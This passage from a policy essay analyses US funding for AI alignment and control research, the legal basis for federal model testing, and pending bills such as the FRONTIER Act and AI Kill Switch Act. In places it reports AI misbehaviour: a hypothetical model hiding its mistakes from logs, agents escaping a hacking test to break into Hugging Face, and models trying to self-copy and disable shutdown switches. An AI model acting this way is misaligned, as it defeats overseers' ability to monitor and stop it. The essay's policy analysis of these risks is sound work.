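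NSF's wider budget troubles could undo some of this. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan complained that the administration was giving NSF sweeping new tasks, including work on interpretable AI, while "gutting" the agency. The complaint is fair because, besides a project grant, a university needs graduate students and computers, which other NSF programs often pay for.

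The table sorts the main items by purpose.

| Item | Main purpose | Public sum |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum's research requests, 2024 | Alignment, security, reliability and civil liberties | None given |
| Draft guidance on misuse, 2025 | Misuse testing, with a part on protecting models | Within NIST's AI budget |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative, 2026 | Protecting models and agents | Within NIST's AI budget |
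| June 2026 order on finding flaws | Defending other software | No new money |
| CAISI's rapid testing | Misuse testing and model weaknesses | $11 million requested for 2027 |
| CAISI's evaluations on speech and values | None of the four | $5 million requested for 2027 |
| AI Forge | Alignment, military reliability and protection against attack | $750,000 to $3 million per project |
| NSF's AI institutes | General AI research | $100 million |
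| NSF's part of the open-model project | General AI research | $75 million |

Public budgets don't give enough information to calculate total spending on any of the four purposes. About $45 million of NIST's 2026 money for AI was for work outside CAISI, and the submission doesn't divide it between, say, interpretability and cybersecurity. Agencies also don't always commit all the money they are given. In 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI. The Energy Department's tests for nuclear risks are part of its much larger nuclear security work, and IARPA's budget is secret. A single interpretability grant might also serve two purposes, so the totals would depend on whether it was split between them or counted twice.

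Judging by the totals for whole programs, the only new money that officials clearly tied to one of the four purposes was for CAISI's testing. Alignment research depended mostly on AI Forge, which had nothing under way by the end of August.

### Whether "control" means control by operators

A security purpose could help alignment research by giving it a powerful sponsor, or it could narrow the research to what the sponsor needs. The word "control" is a good test of which happens, because it has two easily confused meanings. Operators control a model if they can direct it, monitor it and shut it down. Alignment researchers often use "AI control" to mean safeguards that still work when a model acts to defeat them.

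Suppose an Army unit uses a model to plan supply convoys, and the commander can change its goals, read its log and switch it off at any time. If the model has learned to leave its mistakes out of the log, she would see no reason to use these controls. She would need a way to detect the deception, or a check on the convoys that did not rely on the log, rather than a better off switch.

The government's documents mostly used "control" in the operators' sense. In the 2024 memorandum, "controls" were safeguards that should be made more secure and reliable. The Action Plan called for research on "AI control systems," without defining them, and for a hackathon to test "use control," which most naturally means limits on who may use a system and for what. "Controllability" in Trump's June 2026 memorandum could include detecting deception, since a model that falsifies its log isn't really being monitored,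 but the definition doesn't require anyone to study the problem.

AI Forge came closer to the researchers' meaning. According to Granted AI, its work on control is supposed to produce "strong, verifiable evidence of bounded, auditable, and reliable model behavior." A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would fail that standard, so a university could reasonably propose a project on deception. DARPA has reason to pay for such work because a military officer who must trust a model with lives needs stronger evidence than a customer planning a holiday.

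Interpretability research also benefited from the security purpose, but its intended audience is narrow. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the goal as AI that is "understandable to its operators." Operators are the right audience for a model that picks targets. When a hiring model rejects a qualified woman, however, the operator is the employer, and the woman needs the explanation. The same technique might serve both, but a project can meet DARPA's goal without producing an explanation she could use. Biden's 2024 list, which put interpretability alongside civil liberties, gave agencies more reason to consider people like her.

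Adversarial robustness, the remaining subject in AI Forge, is mostly about protecting models from attack. An earlier DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, dealt with attackers who deceive a model, for example by altering an image so that the model misidentifies a vehicle. Resistance to such attacks is valuable and would also make jailbreaks harder, but it offers little protection against a model that deceives people.

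Supporters of alignment research had good reasons to welcome AI Forge. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the program's groundwork a crucial step toward bringing alignment research into government and military use. Participants are expected to share their results with one another, preferably under open-source licenses, so a method developed for a military planner could also be used in a hospital. The administration had also dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute by then, and research on interpretability and control might have had trouble finding support if it was labeled as safety work.

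The most important limit is in the forum's report, DARPA (2026), which says that AI Forge will focus on foundational research "unique to national security needs" and will not duplicate commercial efforts. DARPA hopes to reduce the risk of this research enough for frontier companies to invest in it. Leaving companies to pay for what they would study anyway is a sensible use of public money, but the central problems of alignment are not unique to national security. A model can hide its mistakes in commercial use as easily as in military use. A reviewer who applied DARPA's phrase strictly would prefer a proposal about models on a jammed battlefield network to one about deception in general.

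When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA program but wanted it to add subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI agents interact. A year later, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. Neglect by industry is a better criterion for choosing subjects, because a company may neglect a subject that does not affect its sales, whether or not the subject has a special military use.

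## Whether the legal basis caused the priorities

The legal basis only partly explains why officials tested frontier models mostly for hacking and weapons, and why little of their research money clearly went to alignment. Presidents relied on security authority, and defense law did limit what the government could force companies to report. But those limits did not apply to the published testing, which officials did with companies' consent or on public models. Governments that used no defense law also drew up similar lists of dangers.

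### The causal argument

The argument has four premises:

- A defense power justifies only questions connected to defense.
- The agencies that hold such powers favor the risks they already know.
- Secrecy keeps out researchers who would study other risks.
- Developers and researchers concentrate on whatever the government tests.

If all of these hold, Biden's choice of the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 2023 helps explain why the government had published no test for loss of control three years later.

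Defense law does narrow the questions officials can ask. Under the DPA, an official could ask whether a model helps people make pathogens but had no good basis to ask whether it rejects qualified women. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for weapons risks, hacking, the effects of using tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Three months later, Biden's interim list for compulsory reports kept a version of every item except the societal risks. This change would be expected if the legal basis narrowed the questions, because the reports needed the DPA's authority and the promises needed none.

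However, the limit matters only when the government compels an answer, and the government did not compel any for the tests it published. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden told AISI to consider discrimination. AISI published no test for it, although no statute prevented it from doing so.

The evidence that agencies favor familiar risks is also mixed. The TRAINS taskforce, made up mostly of security agencies, left autonomy and civil rights off its list of subjects. Trump's choice of the NSA to designate models by their hacking ability also seems to fit this pattern. But a president already worried about hacking would naturally pick the NSA, so the priority may have led to the choice of agency. Security agencies can also take up unfamiliar risks. The NSA and CISA helped write the October 2026 guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions, and DARPA funds interpretability research.

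Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice what officials have neglected. But scientists can still study deception in public models when a hacking benchmark is classified. Their bigger obstacle is access to unreleased models, which companies control. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave them access.

There is least evidence that developers follow the government's choice of tests. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials but has not said how. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a policy blueprint that OpenAI published the day after Trump's June order. In it, OpenAI asked CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, a danger the order does not mention.

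### Rival explanations

Misuse is easier to measure than deception. A hacking challenge has a right answer, so a computer can score it. Someone testing for deception has to work out what the model is hiding, and a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well until the test ends. METR ran into this problem in 2024, when it could suggest specific tests for hacking but not for evading human control.

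Difficulty does not explain the lack of tests for discrimination, though. A tester can give a hiring model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and count the rejections, which is no harder than running a hacking test.

Another explanation is that officials borrowed the companies' own list of dangers. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023 that dealt with catastrophic misuse and with models acting autonomously. Four days before Biden signed his order that October, OpenAI announced a team to study persuasion, hacking, weapons and models that copy themselves. Both companies had been talking to the White House for months, so nobody can say exactly who influenced whom, but they named these dangers before any president had used a defense power to address them. This explanation accounts well for the government's attention to weapons and hacking, but not for the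 missing tests of loss of control, because the companies had autonomy on their lists too.

Anthropic's Mythos model is the best explanation for the June 2026 order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the model reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, then talked about releasing models "after they've been proven safe." But Mythos appeared in April 2026, so it can't explain the hacking tests of 2024 or the mission that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025. And if alarming events set priorities, the Hugging Face break-in should have drawn as much federal attention to control as Mythos drew to hacking. It led to some voluntary guidance but no publicly known new federal test.

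Politics best explains why civil rights disappeared from the priorities. In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, which nothing in defense law required.

The two presidents' orders also count against the claim that the legal basis narrowed the priorities. Biden's order relied on a defense statute and covered evasion of human control, while Trump's June 2026 order named no statute and selects models only by hacking ability. If defense law had narrowed the priorities, Biden's list should have been the shorter one. Trump did still hand the work to the NSA, which could suggest that the choice of agency shaped the priorities, but not that the legal power did.

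### California, New York, the EU and Britain

Comparing the laws of other governments is a better test. If regulators without security authority chose a very different list of risks, that would suggest the legal basis influenced US priorities.

California and New York legislate under a state's general power to protect its residents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models helps developers comply with the AI Act, a law about the European single market that exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The UK AI Security Institute is a research body in the science and technology ministry and can't compel companies to do anything.

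| Risk | California and New York laws | EU code of practice | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | Yes, in its research |
| Discrimination | No | As a possible violation of rights | No |

All of them cover weapons and hacking, so the US government did not need a defense statute to choose those subjects. They all cover loss of control too. The state laws also address serious crimes, such as theft or extortion, that a model commits with little human involvement.

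The states had the power to include discrimination in their bills but left it out. CSIS found that current state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring model could reject a million applicants without meeting that definition. A law limited to catastrophes therefore excludes unfair hiring about as firmly as one limited to national defense. States can address such harms in other laws, but the EU has gone further by including rights violations in its rules for the models themselves.

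Company influence probably explains much of the similarity. CSIS notes that the state bills that became law matched what the industry was already doing, while the most demanding bills failed. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

The main objection to this comparison is that the lists are not independent. According to CSIS, Biden's order inspired the states' high compute thresholds. Legislators may have copied its choice of risks too, in which case the matching lists would be a result of the federal legal basis rather than evidence against its importance. This may be partly true, but the companies' July 2023 promises, which had no connection to the DPA, already contained most of the list.

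Britain is the most useful case for loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That looks very much like what Lutnick did to the American institute four months later. Yet in July 2025 the British institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. That is more than CAISI's whole regular budget for 2026. An institute can evidently put "security" in its name, drop bias, and still fund alignment research. The British institute's much larger budget probably mattered more than its name.

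The legal basis best explains why the reports that Biden compelled did not cover discrimination. It explains little of the attention to weapons and hacking. The difficulty of testing for loss of control, CAISI's small budget and the administration's choices better explain why those tests are missing.

### What the pending bills would cover

Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so its members can write an AI law without mentioning defense. Three proposals from the summer of 2026 show how some members would use that freedom.

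Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
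|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Commerce, with CAISI as a separate agency | Commerce | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency |
| Main size test | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for big developers | Systems that took over $100 million of computing |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| State laws | Blocks those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Blocks new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No general override |

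The draft is the broadest of the three. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) counts 45 sections, including some on schools and labor market data. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI.

The narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk much as California does. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or a user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including the military's own use of AI.

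That definition covers a model that guides an amateur through making a pathogen, provided that enough people could be hurt. It doesn't cover a model that lies to a retailer about inventory or the biased hiring model, although states could still apply their civil rights laws to the employer. But if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unlike an official using the DPA, Commerce would not have to connect the deception to a defense customer.

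The bill would also have applied to the Hugging Face break-in if the prototype's training exceeded 10^26 operations. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it would require companies to report "loss of control" incidents within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued about whether the break-in qualified, but they would have had little time before the deadline. Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These duties would have given officials some warning about the prototype and prompt news of the attack, though they might not have prevented it. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add requirements for containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker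 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

Like the 2023 order, the bill would not cover a small model tuned for hacking, and it lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The EU's approach is better because it can designate smaller models individually.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mostly about loss of control. Developers would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut a model down. Homeland Security could order a developer to act if it determined that an incident had occurred, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or resisting a shutdown. Ignoring the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

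The bill's printed text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the attack the trigger for the bill. The bill may not cover the attack, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. Congress should settle this in the text, since a model is quite likely to escape during a test.

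Lieu and Moran's bill is further evidence against a simple legal explanation of the government's priorities. It would become part of the Homeland Security Act, and a security agency would enforce it, yet its central subject is the risk that federal testers had neglected. The FRONTIER Act is also evidence against that explanation. Its sponsors relied on the power over commerce, which would have let them include almost any harm, but they added loss of control and still left out discrimination and jobs.

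### The case for a dedicated statute

Bullock uses the events of June 2026 to make the strongest case for a statute. He argues that even if Commerce was right to restrict Anthropic's models, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and that the company got no due process.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of that improvisation. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Commerce would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could then apply for a hearing, where Commerce would have to produce adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only on new findings. Commerce would have to publish the final order,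 with redactions.

These are improvements on the letter Anthropic received, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under the bill could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

The bill would also stop officials from using other laws for the same purpose. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the emergency procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text names the president and covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model's release, so it might apply even to a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6.

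It is less clear whether the clause would have blocked the June 12 letter. Lutnick said he feared that foreign military intelligence would exploit the models. Commerce could argue that this is an ordinary export concern, which the clause does not cover. Anthropic would answer that officials actually feared a catastrophic cyberattack, and it would win if a court agreed that this was a substantial part of the reason for the letter. The supply chain risk label would survive, because the Pentagon imposed it in a dispute about contract terms.

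Bullock also wants a statute so that the government can build expertise before it is needed. He thinks AI may require serious regulation within ten years, perhaps within two, and that only the federal government could carry it out. Rulemaking is a large part of his case. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits, but developers pay the auditors, who will be tempted to compete by causing the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of careless auditors.

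Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would have another year after the first suitable auditor was licensed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no private market for such audits exists yet, and argues that the government must do the checking itself at first. That seems right, and it would require a much better funded CAISI.

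### The case against

Opponents object most to overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as drafted. He would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects. But the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" is new to this area of law, and he expects courts to read it as overriding more state rules than those.

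The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to the trade he describes. Its sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork. But the California, New York and Illinois laws are already very similar, which weakens that argument. A stronger federal law would justify losing the state laws, but only if Commerce enforced it, and Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety. The override has no expiry date, so a state unhappy with lax federal enforcement could not wait three years for it to end, as it could under the draft.

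Some critics fear too much enforcement, because a statute that lets officials shut down a model gives that power to every administration, including one that a federal judge found had punished Anthropic for its speech. The Center for American Progress also distrusts Trump but still wants Congress to act, perhaps with a right to override an order. On balance, the Center's conclusion is better. Officials have already shown that they can take a model offline without a new law, so refusing to pass one would leave companies without a procedure and would not take the power away from officials.

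A shutdown order might also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. That risk is a reason to fund research on controlling models alongside any legal duty.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress, in which Democrats are set to hold both chambers, could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto such legislation, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
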